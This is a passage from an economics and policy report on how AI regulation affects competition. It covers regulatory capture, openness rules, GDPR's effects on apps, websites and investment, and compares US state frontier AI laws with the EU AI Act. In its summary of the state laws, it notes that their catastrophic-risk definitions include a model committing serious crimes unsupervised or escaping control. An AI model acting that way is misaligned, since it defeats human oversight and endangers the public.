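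The effect on competition also depends on whether a rule's costs are fixed. An annual audit costs the same however much a firm sells, so it gives a surviving rival no immediate reason to raise its prices. The dominant firm gains only if the audit makes some rivals leave the market or stay out of it. The traditional theory was about costs that vary with output, as Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, but many proposed AI duties impose largely fixed costs. We also can't tell from the theory why a company supports a rule, since a large developer that sincerely fears an accident may lobby for the same rule as one that wants to burden its competitors.

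### Rules that an industry obtains for itself

Legislators could create either of these advantages by accident. But Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation deliberately and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Economists call this theory regulatory capture, though Stigler's article doesn't use the phrase.

His reasoning starts from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry can use this power to obtain subsidies, keep out new firms, weaken substitutes for its products or fix prices. It will often prefer barriers to subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. Each firm in the industry has a lot to gain, while the cost is spread over millions of people who each lose too little to study the matter. The firms can also offer a political party votes and money. A politician who turns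 down ten industries will therefore face determined opposition from all of them and gain little support from the voters who benefit.

Stigler's main example was the railways' fight against lorries. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. States with shorter railway journeys, where lorries were a greater threat to the railways, set stricter weight limits. An AI law would resemble these limits if it imposed strict rules only on open models good enough to replace a paid service.

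However, Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that states with long railway journeys may have had fewer people living near the roads, and so less reason to fear heavy lorries. They also note that Stigler's theory fitted the following years badly, as the United States deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, and adopted environmental rules that industry opposed. The economist Sam Peltzman later revised the theory so that regulators seek support from consumers as well as companies.

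Politics can also favour small firms. When the American government rationed oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they used each day, and the largest 3.8 per cent. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market. An exemption for small AI developers might arise for a similar reason.

Capture is likely to fail when the people who would lose are few, rich and organised. Stigler found that members of licensed occupations were less often employed by businesses, which have the means and the motive to resist licensing. Open weights have defenders of this kind, since chip makers, cloud companies and application developers all profit from them. Many technology companies signed the July 2026 letter opposing premature restrictions. This opposition would make it hard for developers of closed models to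 obtain a rule against open ones. The defenders of open models might instead win an exemption that is broader than the public interest justifies.

### Waiting for a licence

A licence can favour large firms even if nobody has captured the regulator. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of drug approval, where large, established companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can.

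Delay adds to that cost. Suppose a start-up has $12 million in cash and spends $1 million a month until it can sell its first model. If approval always takes nine months, the start-up has $3 million left. If approval takes either three months or 15, with equal probability, the average is still nine, but the start-up has an even chance of going bankrupt. A company with other products on sale can survive the longer wait, although it may lose more money than the start-up had. Investors who foresee the risk may not fund the start-up.

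Officials may also treat established firms better without any improper motive. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, modelled a regulator who gradually learns about a product and must decide when the evidence is good enough to approve it. Larger and older firms can get more favourable decisions from such a regulator, partly because the regulator knows them better. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010) found that the first products in a niche can also get easier treatment than later ones, even if the later ones are better.

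Large firms do not always have this advantage. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, modelled firms that test their products before applying for approval. When the testing phase is short, the regulator is more likely to reject good products from small firms and to approve bad ones from large firms, which can test more cheaply. When it is long, the pattern reverses.

Delay is not a serious obstacle if small firms can sell an earlier version during the review, if investors will fund them while they wait, or if the law sets a short deadline after which firms may go ahead. A review limited to 30 days, like the voluntary American one, would cost the start-up in the example $1 million and leave it solvent.

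### Rewarding developers for openness

Rules can also favour open developers. The EU, for example, exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how a company responds when a regulator decides how open a model must be to qualify for such an exemption.

Their model has two players. A generalist has built a general-purpose model, and a specialist may adapt it for a particular field. The regulator first announces a threshold θ, the minimum openness for a model to count as open, and a penalty p for any model below it. The penalty includes the cost of duties from which open models are exempt. The two players then bargain over revenue, and the generalist chooses an openness ω between 0, which means no release, and 1, which means publishing everything with no limits on use.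 Finally, the specialist decides how much to improve the model.

Let A be the model's performance before the specialist's work and B its performance afterwards. Revenue is equal to B. The payoffs are:

Generalist: [εω + δ(1 − ω)]B − Aω − cB(1 − ω) − p

Specialist: [1 − δ(1 − ω)]B − (B − A)²/ω − cBω

The generalist earns a share δ of revenue to the extent that the model is closed, and a reputational benefit ε to the extent that it is open. It covers the cost of preparing an open release and running the model for customers, and it pays p only if ω is below θ. The specialist keeps the rest of the revenue and covers the cost of improving the model and running it on its own machines. Improving the model costs less when the model is more open. The constant c sets the running costs.

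Qiu and colleagues work through a weak model, with A = 0.1, c = 0.05 and ε = 0.1.

| | No rule | Threshold 0.6, penalty 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness chosen | about 0 | 0.6 |
| Generalist's bargained share, δ | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Final performance | 0.102 | 0.275 |
| Generalist's payoff | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| Specialist's payoff | 0.048 | 0.109 |

Under the rule, the generalist's 97 per cent share applies only to the 40 per cent of the model's value that remains closed. The specialist therefore keeps about 61 per cent of revenue and has good reason to improve the model. Without a penalty, a generalist with a 97 per cent share would keep the model closed and take nearly all the revenue, so the specialist wouldn't agree to those terms. Both players gain from the penalty because it makes the generalist's commitment to openness believable.

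With δ at 0.97, staying closed would earn the generalist about 0.092 before the penalty and 0.042 after it, which is less than the 0.058 it gets by opening the model. A penalty below roughly 0.035 would therefore not change its decision. Qiu and colleagues' general formula for this break-even penalty gives a much higher figure because it assumes that opening the model doesn't affect final performance, whereas in this example opening it more than doubles performance.

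A higher penalty changes what the generalist releases only if it crosses the break-even point. Below that point, the generalist pays the penalty and keeps the model closed, and once it complies, raising the penalty further has no effect. A stricter openness threshold, θ, matters only when the penalty is high enough to make compliance worthwhile. The generalist then opens the model just far enough to qualify, so raising θ makes the model more open until paying the penalty becomes cheaper than complying. If both the penalty and the threshold are too high, the generalist may withdraw the model.

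Better models are harder to open, because their owners can earn more by keeping them closed. In another of the paper's examples, where A is 1, each player earns about 0.49 without any rule. A stricter threshold that the generalist still chooses to meet then shifts income from the generalist to the specialist instead of benefiting both. A uniform penalty could open up weak models while the leading companies pay it and keep theirs closed, so Qiu and colleagues suggest a penalty that depends on features such as the model's performance.

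The model behind these results assumes a simple market with a single generalist, so it can't show whether a rule would help a new developer challenge an established one. It also treats openness as a single scale, although a developer might publish its weights but keep its training data secret.

### When compulsory openness backfires

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, add a competitor and a second period. In the November 2026 version of their paper, an incumbent developer first chooses how open to make its model and whether to charge a high or low fee per unit of use. A deployer, such as a company building a coding assistant, then decides how much effort to put into adapting the model. In the second period, an entrant offers a rival model at the low fee, and the deployer chooses between the two models.

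Openness helps the incumbent by making its model easier to adapt, which increases use. It also threatens the incumbent, because published tools and designs make the rival model easier to adapt later. Meanwhile, the deployer gains experience that is useful only with the incumbent's model. Let η be the incumbent's openness and Q the deployer's effort, both in the first period, and let k be the strength of learning from experience. If both developers offer the same terms in the second period, the deployer stays with the incumbent when kQ is at least as large as η.

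The incumbent has three strategies. Under Harvest, it opens the model fully, charges the high fee and lets the deployer leave. Under Defend, it still charges the high fee but restricts openness to keep the deployer. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee, which encourages so much use that the deployer's experience outweighs the effect of greater openness. The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its numerical examples, in which η can be at most 1.5.

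| Learning, k | Strategy | Openness, η | Fee | Deployer's effort, Q | Second-period supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 1.50 | 2.50 | 3.13 | Entrant |
| 0.20 | Defend | 0.33 | 2.50 | 1.67 | Incumbent |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 1.41 | 0.50 | 5.42 | Incumbent |

If the government requires full openness, the incumbent in this model can no longer keep the deployer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee and switches to Harvest. When k is 0.26, openness rises slightly, from 1.41 to 1.50, but the fee rises from 0.50 to 2.50 and the deployer's effort falls from 5.42 to 3.13. Welfare, defined as all profits plus the benefit to consumers, falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by 8.4 in the second, when the rival model is easier to adapt. Total welfare falls from about 159 to 154, which Xu and colleagues call an openness trap. The entrant gains, but the incumbent, the deployer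 and consumers all lose, so a rule can weaken an incumbent's position and still make most people worse off.

In this illustration, the trap occurs only in a narrow range of k. The incumbent chooses Dominate when k is above 0.237, but the mandate lowers welfare only when k is above 0.257, and the model's assumptions hold only up to 0.267. If k is 0.20, the mandate forces the incumbent to abandon Defend, and welfare rises from about 56 to 154. If k is 0.10, the incumbent is already fully open, so the mandate changes nothing.

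The trap can also disappear when the deployer's experience is useful with the rival model. With the same numbers, it disappears if experience lowers the cost of adapting the rival model even a fiftieth as strongly as it lowers the cost of adapting the incumbent's. It can also disappear if the rival benefits less from published information. Information given to a regulator in confidence need not help a rival at all, so reporting duties don't necessarily carry the same risk, though Xu and colleagues do not show that confidential disclosure would be better overall.

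A subsidy for using AI can also backfire. Suppose the government pays the deployer 0.50 for each unit of use. The extra use makes a high fee more attractive to the incumbent, which may move from Dominate to Defend. In another of the paper's illustrations, where the low fee is 0.80 and k is 0.185, the formulas imply that the incumbent raises its fee from 0.80 to 2.50. The deployer then pays 2.00 after the subsidy, more than twice what it paid before. The incumbent also reduces openness, and the deployer's effort falls in both periods. Welfare falls even before subtracting the cost of the subsidy. At lower values of k, however, a small subsidy can move the incumbent from Defend to Harvest. This benefits both developers, the deployer and consumers, though not necessarily by more than the subsidy costs.

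These results depend on several assumptions. The incumbent can choose only between two fees, so it cannot respond to a mandate by raising its fee slightly. The competing models are equally capable, and the deployer considers only its current profit when choosing how much effort to make. Most importantly for open weights, Xu and colleagues assume that the deployer buys access from the developer, and leave out the option of downloading the model and running it independently or through another host. If deployers could easily do that, an incumbent would struggle to charge the high fee that creates the trap.

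Neither model includes catastrophic harm to people outside the market. Qiu and colleagues include the generalist's cost of managing the safety risks of an open release, but not the harm from accidents. They assume that openness and performance are generally beneficial and say that a regulator would also have to consider safety. Xu and colleagues count only profits and consumer benefits. Even where their mandate does the most good, a government would have to subtract the expected harm from release. When k is 0.20, the mandate's gain of about 98 would disappear if full openness added more than that in expected losses to outsiders.

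## What earlier regulation did to small firms

Economic models show how a rule could favour large firms, but not how often this happens or how big the advantage is. To find out, economists have studied earlier laws. The closest well-studied case is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that the EU passed in April 2016 and began enforcing on 25 May 2018. A firm anywhere in the world must obey it when serving people in the EU and handling their personal data. The firm needs a legal basis for using the data, such as consent, and must let people see, correct or erase it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

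GDPR took effect across the EU on the same day, so researchers can easily see what changed afterwards but struggle to find similar firms that the law did not affect.

### Fewer new apps

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when GDPR took effect. By the end of 2018, the store had about a third fewer apps than a year earlier. The number of new apps fell by 47 per cent.

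Janßen and colleagues looked for a group of apps unaffected by GDPR and did not find one. In the year after GDPR, 42 per cent of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did between 38 and 50 per cent of apps from six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. The researchers attribute this to GDPR's worldwide reach, but the same pattern would appear if something else had removed the apps.

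Google itself may have removed many of the apps that disappeared around the time GDPR took effect. A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) points out that Google announced a minimum technical standard in December 2017 and then, for the first time, removed outdated apps in bulk. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, almost two months before GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and the number in its store did not change in the quarter when GDPR took effect. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies and concluded that the timing did not fit, but they had overlooked this purge. They also found that apps with access to sensitive data were about twice as likely to disappear as other apps. GDPR could explain this, but so could another Google campaign, against apps that collected such data without a privacy policy.

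Google's purge is a weaker explanation for the fall in new apps, because their number also halved in Apple's store. The fall began before GDPR took effect, perhaps because developers expected the law or because the market was maturing. In an October 2019 survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, but its results make it doubtful that GDPR caused the whole decline. The decline lasted, with about 60,000 new apps a quarter appearing in Google's store in 2020, compared with about 200,000 in 2016 and 2017.

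### Websites and their suppliers

Most websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. Under GDPR, a website can be liable for what its vendors do with visitors' data, so it has a reason to use fewer vendors and to prefer well-known ones.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that made the scans look like visits from France. They scanned the sites once just before the deadline and 13 times between then and December 2018. In the first week, the average number of vendors per website fell from 14.5 to 12.4. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index of concentration among vendors rose from 146 to 171. The table shows how much of the change lasted.

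| | Change after 1 week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | −14.4% | +0.3% |
| Concentration, all vendors | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Concentration, advertising | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Concentration, audience measurement | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Concentration, social media | +3.8% | −3.6% |
| Concentration, hosting | +2.3% | −1.5% |

Google and Facebook accounted for the entire initial increase in concentration, and concentration among the other vendors fell by 6 per cent. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 99 per cent of the time.

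Johnson and colleagues had no control group and only one scan from before the deadline. Most of the drop in vendors came within days of the deadline, so it is hard to explain without GDPR. The recovery is harder to interpret. Websites had been adding vendors for years and may have resumed. They may also have noticed that nobody was enforcing the law, since regulators fined no one in this industry until the end of 2020. If so, the effect on competition faded because compliance declined, and stricter enforcement might have favoured Google for longer.

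Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites for 12 months before GDPR and six months after, so they could allow for existing trends. They found that concentration rose by only 1.7 per cent. In index points, the rise was 16, against 25 in the other study. The gap is wider in percentage terms because Peukert and colleagues defined the market in a way that gave a much higher starting figure. Their main data also came from computers in California, so it recorded the pages that websites show to Americans. Google's share of the whole market rose by 0.3 percentage points, to about 30 per cent. Its share of analytics rose by 1.4 points, while its share of video services fell by 1.1.

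The longer record is also stronger evidence that GDPR was the cause. European websites with European visitors immediately cut their connections to outside vendors by 7.6 per cent, while websites with no legal link to the EU cut theirs by 2.2 per cent. Piracy websites, which tend to ignore the law, made no significant change. Overall, connections soon began rising again, but websites continued to use fewer outside cookies, the small files that identify a returning visitor. Less popular websites made most of the cuts.

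### Investment in young firms

Investors can respond to a law before it closes any businesses. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture capital deals in the EU with those in the United States and elsewhere from 2014 to 2019. After GDPR took effect, the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26 per cent relative to the United States. First-round deals, which get new companies started, fell by 18 per cent. The drop for ventures up to three years old was 30 per cent, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021).

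This study has a better comparison group than the others, and EU and American deals followed similar trends before 2016. But the comparison may exaggerate Europe's loss if investors moved money from Europe to America. Suppose each had 100 deals and ten moved to America. Europe would have lost 10 per cent of its deals, but its total of 90 would be 18 per cent below America's 110.

The estimates have also changed as the researchers added data. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, had only about four months of data from after the deadline and put the fall in deals at 17.6 per cent. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, separated American investors from European ones. EU deals led by Americans fell by 21 per cent relative to deals in the United States, while those by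 EU investors fell by 13 per cent, which was not statistically significant. A later version of the paper, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), also compared industries that depend heavily on data with others. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19 per cent.

The best-supported finding is that American investors became warier of young European companies that depend on data. They may have found it harder than local investors to judge what the law required. Many responded by joining deals led by European investors. Their withdrawal weakened over time, according to *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, but a start-up that failed to raise money in 2018 may not have survived long enough to benefit.

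### Concentration and welfare

A law can reduce entry and still do more good than harm. Janßen and colleagues estimated GDPR's harm to app users but not its benefit. The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3 per cent of usage, so most people would hardly have missed them. The apps that developers never launched mattered more, because nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed, and GDPR therefore deterred some that would have succeeded as well as weak ones. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, nearly as much as the total number of new apps.

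In the paper's model of demand, the benefit to users grows roughly in proportion to N^0.64, where N is the number of apps. The exponent is below 1 because apps partly replace one another. Removing 47 per cent of apps at random leaves about 0.53^0.64, or 67 per cent, of the benefit. In the full model, the long-run loss is 32 per cent, assuming GDPR caused the whole fall in entry. If it caused half, the modelled loss is about 15 per cent.

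A government would have to weigh this loss against the value of better privacy, which Janßen and colleagues did not measure. Weighted by usage, the share of new apps requesting access to sensitive data fell from 57 to 47 per cent, although some of that fall continued an earlier trend.

Concentration is an even poorer guide to welfare. Suppose a website stops sending its visitors' data to ten small advertising companies but keeps sending it to Google. Google's market share rises although it has gained no business, and the visitors have more privacy, which was the law's purpose. Similarly, Peukert and colleagues found that Google lost connections to websites, but proportionally fewer than its rivals did. Visitors may still be worse off later if Google uses its stronger position to charge advertisers more or stops improving its products. Peukert and colleagues say they cannot quantify these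 losses.

### Compliance costs and the size of firms

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic estimated how much American employers spent on staff who did compliance work between 2002 and 2014. They combined records of the occupations at each workplace with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. The average firm spent 1.34 per cent of its wage bill on compliance. The percentage rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fell.

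Exemptions for small firms probably help explain this peak among mid-sized firms. The pattern does not show that regulation is a light burden on small firms in general, because the main measure leaves out outside lawyers and accountants, on whom small firms probably rely more, and cannot include firms that never opened.

Exemption thresholds can also reduce innovation by discouraging firms from growing past them. In France, many labour rules, including a duty to set up a works council to represent staff, apply once a firm reaches 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, finds that the share of French firms that innovate drops sharply just below this threshold. Demand from abroad normally leads firms to innovate more, but it has much less effect on firms just below the threshold.

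Aghion and his co-authors then fitted a model of the whole economy to these patterns. The model implies that the rules act like a tax of about 2.5 per cent on profits and reduce total innovation by about 5.4 per cent. The estimate for total innovation depends on the model's assumptions, but the drop near the threshold is visible in the data. The rules discourage only incremental innovation, because the threshold matters little to a firm that expects a breakthrough to take it far past 50 employees.

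### How an American drug law increased entry

Regulation can also make entry easier. In the early 1980s, a company that wanted to sell a copy of an American drug whose patent had expired often had to prove again that the drug was safe and effective. Repeating the clinical trials could cost more than the copy would earn. In 1984, Congress created a shorter route to approval with the Hatch–Waxman Act. The maker of a generic drug now had to show that its product had the same active ingredient and delivered it to the body in the same way, but could rely on the original company's trials for safety and effectiveness. In exchange, the original companies could obtain longer patents to make up for time lost in testing and review.

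Generics rose from 19 per cent of the prescription drugs sold in 1984 to 43 per cent in 1996, counted in tablets, capsules and similar units, according to a 1998 Congressional Budget Office study. The Act contributed by removing an obvious barrier, but states had also begun letting pharmacists substitute generics for branded drugs.

Congress lowered the fixed cost of entry by letting companies that copied drugs rely on existing trial evidence. This did not lower the standard of safety, because regulators would have learned very little from another trial of the same molecule. A small firm with a new drug, however, still needed full trials.

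An AI law could use the same principle. If a developer has already tested a model, a small company that hosts an exact copy should not have to test it again. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards or add abilities, so a regulator could ask a company that adapts the model to test only what the changes might have affected. The regulator would first have to work out which changes are minor. Nobody can check that two models are equally safe as simply as a chemist can check that two tablets contain the same ingredient.

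### How closely AI resembles these cases

GDPR applied to a student with one app as well as to Google. Frontier AI laws cover far fewer developers, so they are unlikely to cause anything like a 47 per cent fall in the number of people releasing models. GDPR did affect some firms it didn't cover, though, since even websites with no legal link to the EU temporarily cut their use of vendors.

App makers also had very little capital at stake, and a few thousand euros in legal fees could exceed everything an app would ever earn. The app study is therefore weak evidence about entry at the frontier, where training costs far more than such fees. It is more relevant to the many developers who adapt open models, since their projects are also cheap and numerous, and it is hard to predict which will be useful. A rule that put duties on all these developers could prevent some valuable models from being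 built without anyone realising it.

Part of GDPR's effect came from lost revenue. In Janßen and colleagues' survey, 38 per cent of developers who relied on advertising said that their income had fallen. Reporting duties would not necessarily reduce revenue, because a developer that has to report its test results can still sell the same product to the same customers. The GDPR estimates therefore probably overstate the harm from laws that mainly require information. They may understate the harm from a ban on releasing weights, which would prevent an open developer from releasing its product at all.

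The website studies may apply better to AI. Website owners kept using Google partly because they could be liable for a vendor's mistakes and a large vendor seemed safer. If an AI law made hospitals or banks liable for faults in the models they use, they would have the same reason to choose a famous supplier over a small one, even if the small developer had no duties under the law. Legislators could reduce this effect by stating clearly what a customer must check before relying on a model.

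Uncertainty is probably another similarity between GDPR and AI regulation. Jia and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that young companies did not know which products complied with GDPR, and that many had to wait for the large platforms they depended on to decide how to comply. Small AI companies often depend similarly on a larger developer's model. Vague duties with large penalties could therefore put off investors even if compliance turned out to be cheap.

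The comparison is weakest for open projects with no revenue and no legal department. A fine capped at a percentage of revenue would be zero for such a project, but GDPR's alternative maximum of €20 million applies however little an organisation earns. A company facing a new duty can raise prices, borrow or hire a lawyer, while a volunteer may delete the project. That loss would not show up in data on wage bills or venture deals. To measure it, researchers would have to track model releases and withdrawals on sites such as Hugging Face, starting well before a law takes effect.

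## Whom AI laws reach and what compliance costs

The frontier AI laws passed so far cover very few people, so they give few volunteers a legal reason to abandon a project. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though SB 315's most expensive duties begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because they are very similar and developers offer the same models everywhere. The EU AI Act reaches many more developers, with duties for every general-purpose model on the European market and separate duties for risky uses of AI, such as screening job applicants.

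### The laws side by side

The American laws share two definitions. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting all companies under common control. The definitions appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California statute, and almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

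| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Any general-purpose model; heavier duties above 10²⁵ operations or if the Commission designates the model |
| Duties of all covered developers | Short transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Short transparency report, incident reports | As in California | Technical documentation, information for firms building on the model, copyright policy, summary of training data |
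| Heavier duties | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | As in California, plus registration and a share of the state's costs | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
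| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Open models | No exemption | No exemption, except for university research | No exemption | Partial exemption, lost above the systemic-risk threshold |

All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

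A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million has few duties under these laws. Before releasing a model, it must publish its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. It can do this in a model card, the description that many developers already publish with a model. It must also report critical safety incidents and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The main fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller one risks little under these laws if it ignores these duties, although employees in California can sue over retaliation.

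Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from their internal use of models. In Illinois, they will also have to pay an outside auditor each year. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must see the unredacted documents, and its fee cannot depend on the result. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), no other state requires such an audit.

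None of the three states bans open release. Their laws count letting other people copy and modify a model as deploying it, so publishing weights triggers the same transparency report as opening a paid service. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control. Risk from information that anyone could find elsewhere doesn't count, unless the other source is also a foundation model. A developer therefore can't exclude a risk with the common marginal-risk argument that a rival's open model already gives the same answers.

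New York first passed a law with different triggers. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, and it covered some distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. The final version dropped both triggers. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. None of the three state laws now covers a company that uses distillation to build a strong model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

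### Europe's exemption and the changes of 2026

The EU's open-source exemption removes two of the four basic duties, which are to prepare technical documentation for regulators and to give information to firms building on the model. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. To qualify, it must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer loses the exemption if it charges for the model, limits it to non-commercial use or requires a separate licence for companies with many users. Open-weight models whose licences make large commercial users negotiate terms therefore probably do not qualify.

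The exemption also ends when a model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. The EU's voluntary code of practice makes some allowance for open models. Özcan and colleagues explain that because developers can't easily monitor a model after publishing its weights, the code encourages them to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to downstream users.

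The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU regulation amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for high-risk uses will now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that the EU already regulates. The Omnibus also widened exemptions for small mid-caps, which are companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). But it kept the structure of the rules for general-purpose models, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Most of the relief therefore went to companies that build or use applications.

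Days later, on 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on models. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that it can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider. Companies that build on someone else's model can now complain if the provider withholds information it owes them, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). This could help small firms, which have little bargaining power with a large supplier.

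### What thresholds measure

The 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy distinguishes thresholds based on the developer's size, the cost of building a model, the model's capabilities and its impact on the world. It recommends thresholds that suit the rule's purpose and are easy to change. It describes training compute as the most attractive measure of cost, but says it works best in combination with others. The report expresses scepticism about thresholds based on the developer's size alone.

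A developer knows its compute budget before training starts, so it can tell early whether a law with a compute threshold will apply. An outsider can only estimate the compute used unless the developer discloses it. Compute's main weakness as a threshold is that it measures effort instead of danger. Better training methods and distillation let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models it was meant to cover.

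A capability threshold would apply to a model that could, for example, give expert-level help with a biological weapon. This kind of threshold is closest to what worries legislators, but nobody knows whether a model meets it until someone tests the model, and a poor test may miss the capability. The threshold also gives developers a reason not to test. California takes a milder approach, requiring large developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explain what they will do when a model reaches them.

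Impact thresholds count users, business customers or incidents. The EU Act lets the Commission designate a model based partly on its capabilities and reach, and presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered European businesses have access. Counting registered users works well for a paid service, but a downloaded model may have none, and by the time anyone can measure its impact it is too late to reconsider the release.

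Revenue is easy to check and indicates whether a developer can afford an audit, but not whether its model is dangerous. In April 2025, investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion although it had no product on sale. If a company like that trained a model with 10²⁷ operations, it would have only the light duties in all three states. However, a start-up controlled by a large company counts as large from the beginning, because the laws include affiliates' revenue.

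Every year from January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions in the state's AI law. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can check this. The legislature would still have to pass any change.

### Falling hardware prices

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, objects to basing reporting duties on compute. In a passage quoted in Jaokar's *Regulatory Capture*, he writes that "today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch," so small companies will eventually cross the threshold without a large company's compliance staff. He adds that reporting requirements tend to grow over time, and that governments should regulate applications, such as medical software, instead of the underlying models.

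An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a well-run training job. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which costs roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. If the cost of computing halves every two and a half years, the same run will cost about $35 million in five years and about $9 million in ten. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028.

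Ng is therefore right that a fixed compute threshold will reach smaller companies. But in the three American states, crossing it brings only the short report and the other light duties. The expensive duties apply only to firms with revenue above $500 million, and cheaper chips do not raise a small firm's revenue to that level. Because the laws do not index the revenue threshold, inflation will slowly lower it in real terms. At 3 per cent a year, $500 million will be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years.

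His objection is much stronger in Europe, where training a model with 10²⁵ operations triggers the heavy duties regardless of the developer's revenue. By the same arithmetic, such a training run costs $14 million now and would cost less than $1 million in ten years. The Commission can raise the threshold, and a developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, but a small company would need lawyers to make that argument. One remedy is a relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used for the largest model to date. Kumar and Manning expected this to catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But it would exempt models with older capabilities that were still dangerous. California's legislators acknowledged this problem in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

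Regulating applications instead of frontier models would not necessarily burden small firms less. Far more start-ups build applications than train frontier models, and the best-known estimates of heavy compliance costs are for applications.

### Who answers for a modified model

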